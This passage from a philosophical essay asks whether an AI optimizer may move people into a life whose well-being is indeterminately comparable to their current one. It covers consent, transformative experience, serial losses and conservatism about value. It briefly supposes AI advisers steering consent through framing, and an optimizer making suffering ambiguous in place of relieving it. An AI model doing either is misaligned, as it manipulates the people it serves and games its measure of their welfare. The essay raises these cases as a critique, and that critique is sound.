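Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose something close to this for AI systems in general. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that support human flourishing. They recognise that this could become paternalism, especially if a system treats well-being as a single objective to maximise. To guard against this, they propose that flourishing should be "user-authored", so that individuals and communities can still decide what a system optimises for. One person might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might choose one that supports her long-term development.

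They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals or enforces them. An optimizer that scored felt experience and moved people to B on its own initiative would be engaging in technocratic imposition, but the same system could help a person who had chosen felt experience as her goal.

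But this assumes that her goals stay fixed while the system serves them. Someone who cares about close friendship in A may stop caring about it in B. She would then be content with her shallow attachments, and the system could claim to be serving her goals when it had changed them. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to direct their own lives, but moving to B may change the person who directs hers.

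### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) explains why such choices are so difficult. She imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire, with immortal strength and new senses. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. You can't imagine their life well enough to compare it with yours, and their enthusiasm reflects the preferences they have as vampires.

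Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definitions of two kinds of change. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it. A personally transformative experience substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, is only the first kind. A diner who has never tried it can't choose between durian and pineapple by which taste she prefers, because she has no value to assign to the taste of durian, so she can't apply a rule of maximising value. The stakes at breakfast are low enough that she can flip a coin. But getting a cochlear implant may be both kinds of change for a man born deaf who has built much of his life around the Deaf community.

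Life B would probably be both as well. Paul's problem comes from ignorance, so it would arise even if B were determinately better than A. But it undermines the third view in particular, because the person who is supposed to settle the comparison doesn't know what B is like. Chang's philosopher can commit herself to intellectual excitement because she has some idea of what it is, but nobody in A has much idea of unbroken delight.

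The philosopher Kauppinen replies to Paul that people can choose rationally by considering goods other than experience, such as friendship, achievement and the use of their rational capacities. A person can apply this to B, because she can understand in advance that her attachments would be shallow and that the system would make most of her decisions. But this helps people who want to refuse B more than people who want to accept it, because someone who cares most about friendship and agency already knows enough to stay in A, while someone drawn to B is attracted mainly by the part she can't imagine.

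The difficulty does not favour leaving the decision to planners either. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences limit informed, rational and authentic planning by groups as well as individuals.

Paul argues that people should decide such cases by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. Someone who does has a reason to move to B, and on Chang's view she could presumably commit herself to discovery. But an AI system that asks for her consent should not mistake her wish to find out for a belief that B is better.

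### Consent that the adviser has produced

An adviser can also influence what people want. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect that people may turn to AI assistants when choosing life goals, which would influence who they want to become. The features that make assistants helpful, such as fluent conversation and close personalisation, also leave users open to inappropriate influence.

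Suppose an assistant describes B to one person as a life of nearly unbroken delight, and to another as a life in which a machine makes most of the decisions. Both descriptions are true, but the first person may agree to the move and the second refuse. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein on cases where people have no prior preference and the presentation of the options creates one. Sunstein says these people will be happy afterwards, and possibly grateful.

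Such influence matters more when the comparison is indeterminate. If an adviser talks someone into a determinately worse life, others can point to the loss as evidence that something went wrong, but there is no such loss if it talks her into B. On the third view, her consent is the whole justification for the move, and an adviser can most easily produce consent in this kind of choice. A partial test is whether she would have refused if she had heard an equally honest description with a different emphasis. If so, her answer depends mostly on the presentation. The system could give her both descriptions, or someone with no interest in the result could advise her, but neither precaution guarantees that her answer is her own.

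### Whether it helps if she approves later

Approval after the move may not make up for doubtful consent before it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) describes a test that Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed for nudges, by which a government steers people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew reports an objection from Paul and Sunstein's earlier work that when a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, people may approve of it afterwards only because it changed their values.

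In their 2025 article, Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test is indeterminate for such choices, since people might be happy whichever they choose. A person who moves to B may come to judge lives by felt experience and be glad she moved, but if she had stayed in A, she might have gone on judging them by friendship and been glad she stayed. Her approval of the life she ends up in therefore can't show which life she should have. Even someone in Life E might say she would never go back.

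Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria might resolve the indeterminacy, although they see serious questions about incommensurability. These criteria can't resolve it for B, because it is indeterminate how B compares with A in welfare.

A person's later rejection of life B is better evidence than her later approval, because living in B shifts people's values in its favour. Someone in B who still wants to return to A wants this despite that shift. A system that moved people to B because they consented would therefore have good reason to keep asking whether they want to leave, and to give a yes more weight than a no.

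### Trials, stages and people who went first

Defenders of the third view can propose an informed trial, in which the person lives in B for a while before deciding. A trial would acquaint her with what the life is like, which Paul says she lacks. Even the first person ever to consider B could have one, though she would have to choose the trial itself without knowing what it is like. It is hard to say how long the trial should last. She would notice the delight on the first day but might take years to notice that old friendships had faded, so a short trial would show her more of B's advantages than its drawbacks. A long trial would show her both, but her values may have changed by then. Even if she could leave at any time, she would then be deciding whether to leave with different values from those she had when she agreed to the trial.

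Another proposal is to move the person in stages, so that she judges each step by values close to the ones she already has. She could go from A to a life with 70 on felt experience and about 53 on relationships and agency, then to one with 80 and 47, and finally to B. She is protected by being able to stop at any point. But each stage gains 10 points on felt experience and loses about 7 on relationships and agency, and every step is as indeterminate as the whole move. Someone who would have refused to move straight to B might accept all three steps, because each step changes the values she uses to judge the next. A system could reduce this risk by asking her at every stage to compare her life with A as well as with the previous stage, and by showing her what she said at the beginning. At the later stages, though, she would be judging A and her earlier words by her new values.

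Advice from people who have already moved is the weakest of the three for judging whether B is better, for the reason Paul gives about vampires. She thinks testimony can help, but only so far. People who live in B are more useful for reporting facts, such as how quickly their friendships faded, which decisions the system took over, and whether those who asked to leave were able to. People who tried B and went back are worth hearing too, especially if an adviser with an interest in the answer would otherwise quote only satisfied people.

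If nobody has gone first, none of this advice exists. An AI system might simulate a satisfied resident of B, but because the system itself would be producing the testimony, it would add nothing to the system's prediction that the first volunteer will be satisfied. She can have a trial and move in stages, but beyond that she is choosing to find out what life in B is like. People who come later will know more than she did about what happens in B, but they will still have to decide for themselves how much friendship is worth.

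## Whether a life that is not determinately worse can still involve a loss

Someone may choose Life B for herself while thinking that she is giving something up. But defenders of the licence argument conclude that if no fact makes B worse than A, the move does her no harm and she loses nothing overall. Three more lives help to test this. A+ is Life A with a small improvement on both readings of well-being, and B− is Life B with a small harm on both. C is a familiar sort of life, like A but somewhat poorer.

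| Life | Felt experience | Relationships and agency | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | | Indeterminate |
| A+ | 65 | 65 | Determinately better | Indeterminate |
| B | 90 | 40 | Indeterminate | |
| B− | 85 | 35 | Indeterminate | Determinately worse |
| C | 50 | 55 | Determinately worse | Indeterminate |

### What "no fact makes it worse" can mean

It is easy to confuse the claim that B is not determinately worse than A with the claim that B is determinately not worse than A. If W stands for "B is worse than A" and Δ for "determinately", the first claim is ¬ΔW and the second is Δ¬W. The first is true if at least one admissible reading does not rank B below A. The second is true only if no admissible reading ranks B below A. Both claims would be true of Life D, which is better than A on both readings. Only the first is true of B, because B is worse than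 A on relationships and agency.

If it is indeterminate whether life B is worse, then B is not determinately worse (¬ΔW). But to conclude that moving someone into B does no harm, where harming someone means making their life worse, a defender needs B to be determinately not worse (Δ¬W), which is false. Inferring the second claim from the first is a scope error, and the phrase "no fact makes B worse" hides it because the phrase can mean either.

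A defender can reply that only a determinate worsening should count as harm, so ¬ΔW is enough to show that the move does no harm. Whether this differs from counting every worsening as harm depends on the theory of indeterminacy. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams compares a rule against breaking promises with a rule against its ever being true that one breaks a promise. In classical logic these are the same rule, because it is true that someone broke a promise exactly when they broke it. The rules differ on theories that give borderline claims an unusual status, such as Parfit's suggestion that these claims are neither true nor false. On that theory, it is not true that the move to B makes the person worse off, so a rule against true worsenings permits it.

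Suppose, as this theory allows, that neither "B is worse" nor "B is not worse" is true. If "B is worse" is true exactly when B is worse, and likewise for "B is not worse", it follows that B is not worse and also that it is not the case that B is not worse, which is a contradiction. Anyone who believes in such gaps therefore has to give up that ordinary connection between truth and fact. Gaps also don't favour the licence by themselves, because a system could instead follow the rule "make sure it is true that nobody ends up worse off", which forbids the move. On a rival theory, borderline claims are both true and false, so it is true that the move makes her worse off, and even the rule against true worsenings forbids it. Williams thinks that anyone who relies on one wording over another has to give positive reasons for it.

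Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* describes a case that makes the proposal about harm look less attractive. It is again indeterminate whether Alpha will survive as Omega, and a broker offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labour that Omega must do later, by force if necessary. Alpha will do the labour herself if she is Omega, but otherwise a stranger will have to do it for her. If only determinate wrongs counted, Alpha could take the holiday and insist that she had exploited nobody. Williams allows her only his weak permission, which protects her from neutral critics, and thinks angst about such choices is appropriate.

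The defender could also treat the comparison as what Broome calls hard incommensurateness, which is how Raz understands such cases. It is then definitely false that B is worse than A, so there is no scope error. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it faces a problem when a system makes more than one move.

### Why indeterminate does not mean equal

Someone who moves between two lives that are exactly equal in well-being loses nothing overall. But an indeterminate comparison is not a tie, so a system that tracked people's well-being could not record the move from A to B as a change of zero. If it did, it would also have to record zero for the move from A+ to B, and the two entries together would imply that A and A+ are equally good, although A+ is better.

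A defender can fairly answer that the argument requires only the absence of a determinate loss, not a change of zero. But "nothing is lost" is then a weaker claim than it sounds. Someone who has lost nothing is, in the ordinary sense, at least as well off as before, and it is indeterminate whether the person in B is at least as well off as she was in A.

The difference also affects how people may look back on a choice. In another of Williams's examples, someone can rescue only one of two cats from a burning house. They may grieve for the other cat, but they can tell themselves that they did the best they could. Williams thinks that after an indeterminate choice with high stakes, a person can reasonably keep wondering whether they did the right thing. If a system's designers moved people from A to B, they could not honestly reassure those people in the way the rescuer can reassure themselves.

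### How an indeterminate comparison absorbs a harm

Suppose that the move to B gives a person lasting headaches, which make her less happy and less able to run her own life. She ends up in B− instead of B, five points lower on both scales. The headaches are bad for her on every reading. Yet B− is still better than A on felt experience and worse on relationships and agency, so it is not determinately worse than A, and the licence argument still permits the move. Even if the headaches lowered both of B's scores by just under 30 points, to about 61 and 11, the comparison with A would remain indeterminate.

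In his work on population ethics, John Broome calls this feature of neutrality "greediness". If adding a person to the world is neutral over a range of levels of well-being, then adding that person along with something bad can also be neutral, so the bad thing no longer counts against the combination. In the same way, the headaches no longer count against the move from A to B.

How much harm can be added to an option without making it determinately worse depends on how far the admissible readings disagree. Williams gives an example with a narrower range. Someone can give a box of goods to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good, or to a charity for homeless people, where it would do 25 units of a different good. The correct weight for the arts is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to homelessness. The arts charity scores 8 against 15 at the lowest weight and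 12 against 10 at the highest. Adding one point to the arts score doesn't settle the choice, because the scores become 9 against 15 and 13 against 10.

A loss can also leave a comparison indeterminate. If the arts score falls by one point, the comparison is still indeterminate, at 7 against 15 and 11 against 10. If it falls by two, the arts charity can at best tie, and no weighting favours it. The same is true of larger losses in the case of lives B and A. If felt experience could have any weight from 30 to 60 percent, as in the example of Wang's proposal, B could lose just under 10 points on both scales and some weighting would still favour it. Careful work on which readings are admissible would therefore reduce how much harm the licence could permit, but it could still permit some harm as long as any real disagreement remained.

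The defender's best reply is to compare each option with all the others, not only with the person's current life. If the system could have moved her to B without the headaches, then B− is determinately worse than another available option. A rule against choosing such options forbids the needless harm but still permits moving her to B.

The reply doesn't help when the headaches are an unavoidable side effect, because B is then not available. The defender can say that there is no hidden harm, since B− is just another life whose comparison with A is indeterminate. That is consistent, but it means that the person's well-being gives no reason to object to any side effect that stays within the limit. If the system's operator would save a little money by moving her out of A, that saving would be enough to justify the move, whether she ended up with 85 and 35 or with 61 and 11.

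An example from Luke Elson, which Broome discusses, points to an even simpler problem. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size doesn't matter to him otherwise. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Wherever we draw the line, Ireland is never better than France. It is worse if France counts as large and equally good if France doesn't.

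A life can involve a loss without being determinately worse than A. Suppose that a system takes 20 points of relationships and agency from someone in A and gives her nothing in return, so that she ends up with 60 and 40. Her life is exactly as good as before on the felt-experience reading, so it is not determinately worse, and the licence argument as usually stated would permit the change. A defender has to amend the argument to cover only moves that at least one reading counts as an improvement. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea that a system may act whenever the result is not determinately worse.

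Indeterminacy can also hide harms to other people. Moving one person from A to B adds 30 points of felt experience to the total and subtracts 20 points of relationships and agency. An optimizer that compared only totals could also take just under 30 points on each scale from somebody else, and the overall comparison would still be indeterminate. The licence argument does not allow this, because it assumes that the move affects nobody else and because the second person has a clear complaint. But an optimizer that added up well-being across a population would not have this protection built in.

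### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

Suppose that the system moves a person from A to B and later from B to C.

| Move | Felt experience | Relationships and agency |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +30 | −20 |
| B to C | −40 | +15 |
| Both moves together | −10 | −5 |

Each move is indeterminate, so the licence argument permits each one. Together they leave her determinately worse off than when she started.

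On the felt-experience reading, the move to C made her worse off, and on the relationships reading, the move to B did. On every reading, one of the moves harmed her, so it is determinate that one of them did, even though no fact settles which.

Broome reaches the same verdict about a version of Sartre's student. One day the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a fairly safe route, and he stays. The next day the safe route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he has ended up with a dangerous journey when he could have had a safer one. Broome holds that the student has definitely done something impermissible, although neither choice was definitely impermissible. He adds that if leaving by the safe route was very nearly better than staying, most of the fault lies in having stayed.

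Defenders who chose hard incommensurateness to avoid the scope error cannot explain the loss this way. On their view, each move definitely did not make the person worse off, yet the person ends up definitely worse off. Broome considers several ways to show that the student goes wrong if his options are incommensurate in the hard sense, and finds none satisfactory. The student's intention to stay might protect him, since people usually stick to their intentions, but he could rationally change his mind. A defender of hard incommensurateness would have to accept that a system can make someone worse off through a series of moves, none of which is a harm.

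In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams tries to prevent such losses. He extends the example in which Alpha can pay for Omega to receive thousands. If Alpha pays the 100 dollars, the broker then offers to return half of it if he agrees to cancel the contract. An Alpha who accepts both deals loses 50 dollars, and Omega gets nothing. On Williams's scale, he ends up with 5 if he is Omega and −95 if he is not, whereas refusing the first deal would have given him 10 or −90. If he decided each time at random, with even odds, he would lose the 50 dollars a quarter of the time.

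Williams's solution is to track which sharpenings are still live. When someone does something that is best on some sharpenings and not on others, the others are no longer live. Investing is best only if Alpha is Omega, so once Alpha has invested, only the sharpening on which Alpha is Omega is left, and it rules out cancelling.

The same method works for lives. Let *w* be the weight on felt experience, from 0 to 1, so that a life's score is *w* times its felt-experience score plus (1 − *w*) times its score for relationships and agency. A scores 60 at every weight, and B scores 40 + 50*w*, so B is better than A when *w* is above 0.4. C scores 55 − 5*w*, so it is better than B only when *w* is below about 0.27. A system that has moved someone from A to B can no longer use a weight below 0.4, so it cannot move her to C.

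Williams offers two interpretations of the scoreboard. It may be mere bookkeeping, which leaves the agent as undecided as before, or the agent may really make up their mind and come to believe that Alpha is Omega. He is attracted to the second interpretation but does not want the theory to depend on it. Bookkeeping would be safer for an optimizer. If the optimizer really made up its mind, moving one person into B would lead it to believe that B was better, and it might then treat that belief as a reason to move everyone else.

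### Whether past choices should bind

Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She defends the view that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality, meaning norms that apply irreducibly to how someone's attitudes or choices at different times fit together. She also thinks that theories about people torn between incommensurable values should guide how we understand people facing indeterminate choices. This suggests that someone in B who now cares most about friendship may choose C, even if she once moved to B for the delight, because her earlier choice doesn't make delight matter more to her now.

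Broome also denies that a past choice has to bind, and criticises Elson's argument for the opposite view. Elson's premise is that if the student turns down the safe route, he ought not to take the dangerous one later. Elson concludes that once the student has irrevocably turned down the safe route, he ought not to take the dangerous one. Broome replies that the premise may stop being true once the student has made his first choice. If both routes were definitely better than staying, the student would have made a mistake by staying, and he should leave by the dangerous route the next day to make up for it as well as he can. Similarly, Broome finds nothing wrong with a student who regrets an indeterminate choice and accepts some loss to reverse it.

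These objections are convincing for people who change their own minds, but much less so for an optimizer that moves somebody else. The student regrets his own decision and bears the burden of correcting it. A system that moves a person by one reading and then by another puts that burden on her, even though she may never have changed her mind.

The requirement on the system can also be moral rather than rational. If a system has taken someone out of A, it seems reasonable to think it has a duty not to leave her determinately worse off than she was there. This present duty arises from a past act, like the duty to return a borrowed book. Moss's thesis concerns norms of rationality, so someone could accept both the thesis and a duty of this kind.

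### What an optimizer would have to remember

To avoid leaving the person determinately worse off than she was before, the system would have to keep a record of every life she has had, not only her original one. Suppose that it moves her from A to B, then to A+, and then to B−. The comparison at each move is indeterminate, and B− is not determinately worse than A. But B− is determinately worse than B, the life she had two moves earlier.

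The system would have to remember refusals too, since Broome's student lost out compared with a journey he never made. Williams's scoreboard is more compact, because the system needs to store only the range of weights consistent with all its choices so far. The move to B restricts *w* to values above 0.4. The move from B to A+ makes sense only if *w* is below 0.5. Moving from A+ to B− would require *w* to be above 0.6, so the system must refuse.

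The record of moves would have to be kept for each person rather than each system. If one company's system moves her from A to B and another's moves her from B to C, each company can truthfully report that its system made a single indeterminate move. The same could happen with one company's system if a software update erased its records between the moves. Williams's theory doesn't cover this, because he writes about one agent making a series of choices.

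A system that decided by tossing a coin would leave no useful record. Williams distinguishes picking an option at random, without a settled disposition towards it, from letting a random device decide. Picking an option means taking a side, which rules out some sharpenings later, whereas tossing a coin rules out nothing, so a later offer can still lead to a loss. He also thinks the toss is impermissible in cases like Alpha's. A fair toss between A and B has the same expected scores as the life halfway between them, 75 and 50, so no reading favours it. Programmers who wanted a system to pick between A and B with a random number would therefore need to make it adopt a reading along with the result.

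This kind of memory has drawbacks. Each indeterminate move can narrow the range of weights, and in the example only those between 0.4 and 0.5 remain after two moves. After many moves, the system would be using a nearly exact exchange rate between delight and friendship that nobody had deliberately chosen and no fact supported. The scoreboard would also stop the system from moving someone partway back from B, to a life with 75 and 50, because that life is better than B only if *w* is below 0.4. If she asked for the move herself, it would be strange for the system to refuse because it had earlier favoured delight.

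Williams mentions another solution, though he thinks it is useless as advice for people. A "hyperplanner" decides, before doing anything, what to do in every situation that might ever arise. Williams compares telling ordinary people to do this with telling them to hit a bullseye from twenty metres. An optimizer could come much closer by adopting one exact weight at the start and always keeping to it. It would then avoid every loss of this kind, but its designers would have to choose the weight for everyone in advance.

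Choosing different weights for different people can also lead to a loss. Suppose Ann lives in A and Ben lives in B. A system moves Ann to B because B gives her delight, and moves Ben to C because C gives him closer relationships. Neither is determinately worse off, but the pair's total falls from 150 to 140 on felt experience and from 100 to 95 on relationships and agency. If Ann and Ben chose these lives themselves, the lower total may be acceptable for the sake of letting people decide. If the system chose for them, it is hard to see what could justify the loss.

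### Counting only goods that are determinately present

So far, the comparison between A and B has been indeterminate because different readings give different weights to clear goods. It can also be indeterminate whether a life contains a good at all. For example, B's attachments might be so shallow that it is indeterminate whether they count as friendships. On some views, moving someone into such a life would be a determinate loss, and the indeterminacy that the licence argument takes to permit the move would instead be a reason against it.

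In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams explains how this could happen with a bower bird that values blue things. If it pecks right, it will create one clearly blue object, and if it pecks left, it will create two that are borderline blue. Suppose the value of an outcome is the number of things of which it is *true* that they are blue. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two objects on the left add nothing, and the bird should peck right. If borderline claims are both true and false, the two objects add two. If truth comes in degrees and each object is blue to degree 0.6, they add 1.2.

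Now suppose that A contains ten clear friendships and B contains ten borderline ones. If a relationship counts only when it is true that it is a friendship, and borderline claims are neither true nor false, then someone who moves from A to B determinately loses all ten friendships. If each relationship in B is a friendship to degree 0.6, she loses the equivalent of four. She keeps all ten only on the theory that borderline claims are both true and false.

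Defenders of the licence argument could escape the scope error by saying that a change counts as a harm only if it is true that it makes someone worse off, and that borderline claims are neither true nor false. But their opponents can use the same theory to say that a relationship counts as a good only if it is true that it is a friendship. The defenders would then have to explain why this requirement applies to harms but not to goods. Perhaps a person can complain only about a harm that has truly happened, while the value of a relationship doesn't depend on what we call it. But that is a further claim, which someone who cares about friendship might well reject.

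Still, the reversed argument doesn't show that leaving the clear region is always a loss overall. B's delight is real, and someone who loses ten friendships may gain enough delight to leave the comparison unsettled. Williams notes that counting only what is true doesn't extend naturally to indeterminacy about how to weigh different goods, the kind A and B were designed to illustrate. The argument is strongest against a life in which every good, including the pleasure, is borderline. Such a life would score nothing on any reading, and moving there from A would be determinately bad.

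If borderline goods count for nothing, so do borderline pains, which makes the view harder to accept. Someone in misery would then be determinately better off in a life where it was unsettled whether she was suffering. An optimizer could exploit this by making people's suffering ambiguous instead of relieving it. Anyone who uses the view against the licence argument has to accept this result or explain why borderline pains count when borderline pleasures do not. The view also has no independent force on the classical approach that Williams prefers, because on that approach a rule about true friendships is just a rule about friendships.

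The licence argument therefore supports, at most, permission for a single move that is an improvement on some admissible reading, made by a system that keeps to a reading on which the move makes sense. Even this assumes that a weak permission is enough when someone else bears the loss. A system that moves someone to B on the felt-experience reading has made her worse off on the relationships reading, and its designers could not truthfully tell her that she had lost nothing.

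## Whether existing lives deserve a preference when the comparison is unsettled

According to the argument from symmetry, anyone who would forbid a move from Life A to Life B but not the reverse needs a reason other than a difference in well-being. One possible reason is that the person is already living Life A. This is separate from the option value of staying, which comes from keeping a choice open, and from moral safety, which concerns the risk of doing wrong.

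### Cohen's reason for keeping what exists

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This conservatism concerns value, not party politics. Cohen gives three grounds for it. First, some things have particular value, meaning that we should value them as the particular things they are and not only for how much value they have. Second, some things have personal value because of their relation to someone. Third, he thinks people should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything.

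*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would tell him to go ahead, but on Cohen's view that person fails to value *David* itself. The paper's example of personal value is a bride who keeps her wedding dress although she could replace it with a finer one.

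The case for preferring what already exists is most persuasive when the valuable things are people. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still had reason to prefer that his first children had lived, however good the later ones were. In Life A, the things worth keeping would be the person's particular friendships, her work and her part in running her own life.

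The reason to preserve an existing life, A, doesn't require A to be determinately better than its replacement, B. It rests on A's own value, and A is a good life on both readings. Nebel states Cohen's principle as a reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with things "of equal or greater value". That wording doesn't mention indeterminate comparisons, but it is easy to extend to them. On the relationships reading, B is worse than A, so there is an ordinary reason to keep A. On the felt-experience reading, B is better, but Cohen's principle still gives a reason to keep A. Since there is a reason to keep A on either reading, it is determinate that there is one.

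It is much harder to say how strong the reason is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far people should honour it when it conflicts with other considerations. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's collection of that name, expresses the bias as the condition that a thing *x* should give way to *y* only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is the extra value *x* has as an existing particular thing.

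Suppose Δ is 30 points for someone in A and counts equally on both readings. B's lead over A on felt experience is no more than 30 points, so B doesn't meet the condition on either reading, and the deadlock ends in favour of A. But Life D is 35 points ahead of A on felt experience and only 20 ahead on relationships and agency, so the same bonus makes that comparison indeterminate, although D was better on both readings before. If Δ is 10 instead, D remains determinately better than A, but B is still ahead on felt experience and the original deadlock returns. With these two readings, no single bonus both rules out moving people from A to B and clearly allows moving them to D.

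If the range of readings were narrower, with felt experience weighted anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, B would be at most 10 points ahead of A, and D would be at least 24.5 points ahead. Any bonus between 10 and 24.5 points would then give both results.

Bader doubts that extra value captures Cohen's thought. If the bearers of value matter in themselves, he argues, giving them more value doesn't help, and it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect. One could develop this into a rule that an optimizer should leave people's lives alone unless the replacement is determinately better. The rule would keep someone in A when only B was available and let her move to D. But it goes beyond what Bader proposes, and a defender would have to explain why respect for a life allows replacing it for the sake of a clear improvement but not for a great deal of delight.

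### The reversal test

A sceptic will suspect that the preference for A is just status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The paper cites a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 percent chose their own and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. People in A and people in B might likewise each prefer what they already have.

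Their test applies to a quantity that can vary continuously, such as human intelligence.

1. Someone claims that raising the quantity would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them whether lowering it would be bad too.
3. If they think so, they must believe that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse.
4. Most values of a quantity are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.
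5. The person therefore has to explain why it is. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

We can apply the test to A and B by treating the degree of optimization as the quantity. Each half-step towards B adds 15 points of felt experience and takes away 10 points of relationships and agency.

| Starting life | Half a step more | Half a step less |
|---|---|---|
| A (60 and 60) | 75 and 50 | 45 and 70 |
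| B (90 and 40) | 105 and 30 | 75 and 50 |

Suppose that people in A think both changes in their row would be bad for them, and people in B think the same about theirs. The first group then considers the life that scores 75 and 50 too optimized, and the second considers it not optimized enough. Neither group can be right, because more optimization is always better on the felt-experience reading and always worse on the relationships reading. Any fixed exchange rate also favours one direction throughout, except the single rate at which all these lives are equal. So although it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, it is determinate that neither is a local optimum.

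A reading that rewards balance could rank a life between A and B as the best. The log mix, for example, ranks the life halfway between them above both, with a product of 3,750 against 3,600. But that result would not support staying in either A or B.

The test therefore defeats the claim that moving away from A in either direction would be worse for people. It doesn't defeat the weaker claim that no change on offer is determinately better, because that claim doesn't imply that A is the best point on the line. But the weaker claim only makes staying permissible, and it does so equally for people in B. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

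"The Reversal Test", by Bostrom and Ord, discusses four reasons to keep a human trait as it is. Evolution may already have set the trait at its best value, the burden of changing it may outweigh the benefit, the change may be too risky, or it may turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. Evolution is a poor guide to whether an existing life is better than a new one, because it selects for reproduction and not for good lives. The worry about becoming a different person is more relevant, but the paper points out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't usually think that is bad for them.

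Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, addresses objections based on transition costs and on becoming a different person. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent unless they do something. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Yet the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves with no poison, so the enhancement would have been good from the start.

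A parallel case for A and B is less decisive. Suppose that an illness is about to take away someone's delight while drawing her closer to her friends, and a permanent treatment keeps her at A. When the illness ends, the treatment will move her to B. If she takes a drug to prevent that, she will forgo 30 points of felt experience but keep her friendships and her control over her life, and many people would find this sensible. The poison example works because nearly everyone agrees that losing intelligence is bad. There is no similar agreement about losing delight, so the double reversal test can't settle the matter. The test does show that "the status quo" can mean either the life someone has now or the life she will have if nobody intervenes, and any rule that an optimizer preserve the status quo must specify which.

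### Whether the preference is a bias

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle is simply status quo bias in the form of a theory. Nebel agrees that the principle supports the bias but thinks this can make the bias rational. He defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, without assuming that every such preference is a mistake. On Cohen's principle, the reason to keep something is that a change would destroy something valuable, not merely that it is the status quo. Still, there is something to destroy only because it already exists.

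Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right, with new road signs and new memories for every driver. Many people would say Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because it is customary. A conservative can agree, since driving on the left has no value of its own, and still want to keep a friendship or a way of life that does.

This allows some preferences to pass the reversal test. Someone who opposes changing human intelligence in either direction can say that both changes would damage something valuable that now exists, such as a culture's way of life, without claiming that the present level is best. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for the change may be stronger. He also doesn't argue that Cohen's principle is true, so his defence will not persuade anyone who rejects it.

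The preference still reverses with the starting point, since a person in A has a reason to keep A but would have a reason to keep B after moving there. Nebel thinks this need not be inconsistent, because her preferences depend on a reference point, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed. She prefers whichever life is her reference point, so she never has both preferences at once. He also doubts that a judgment about which life is better for someone must ignore who she is now. Being a great basketball player would require him to have more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy, and he sees no reason to ignore his actual attitudes when comparing that life with his own.

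In a footnote, Nebel mentions a different defence of the status quo, by Michael Mandler, that fits indeterminate comparisons especially well. Someone may neither prefer one option to another nor be indifferent between them. If she leaves the status quo only for something she likes at least as much, she can avoid ending up with less than she could foreseeably have had. An optimizer that moved people only to determinately better lives would have a similar protection against the series of moves from A through B to the poorer Life C, because it would refuse the first move. This defence is based on the good effects of staying, not on any special value of existing things, and it would support the same policy for people in B.

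Other philosophers have tried to explain why we should preserve something by its features instead of its existence. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu change their example so that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and could destroy it to make a still better statue. That seems much more acceptable than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. They conclude that a shared history explains much of the intuition in Cohen's examples. According to its abstract, *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that consequentialists can explain many of these cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain features of things directly justify conserving them, an approach meant to bypass status quo bias altogether.

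If history is what matters, someone who has spent fifty years in A has a reason to stay, because her friendships there have a past and nothing in B does yet. This is a better reason to favour A than the mere fact that it already exists. But it is weaker for a person of twenty, and anyone who moved to B would gradually gain the same kind of reason to stay there.

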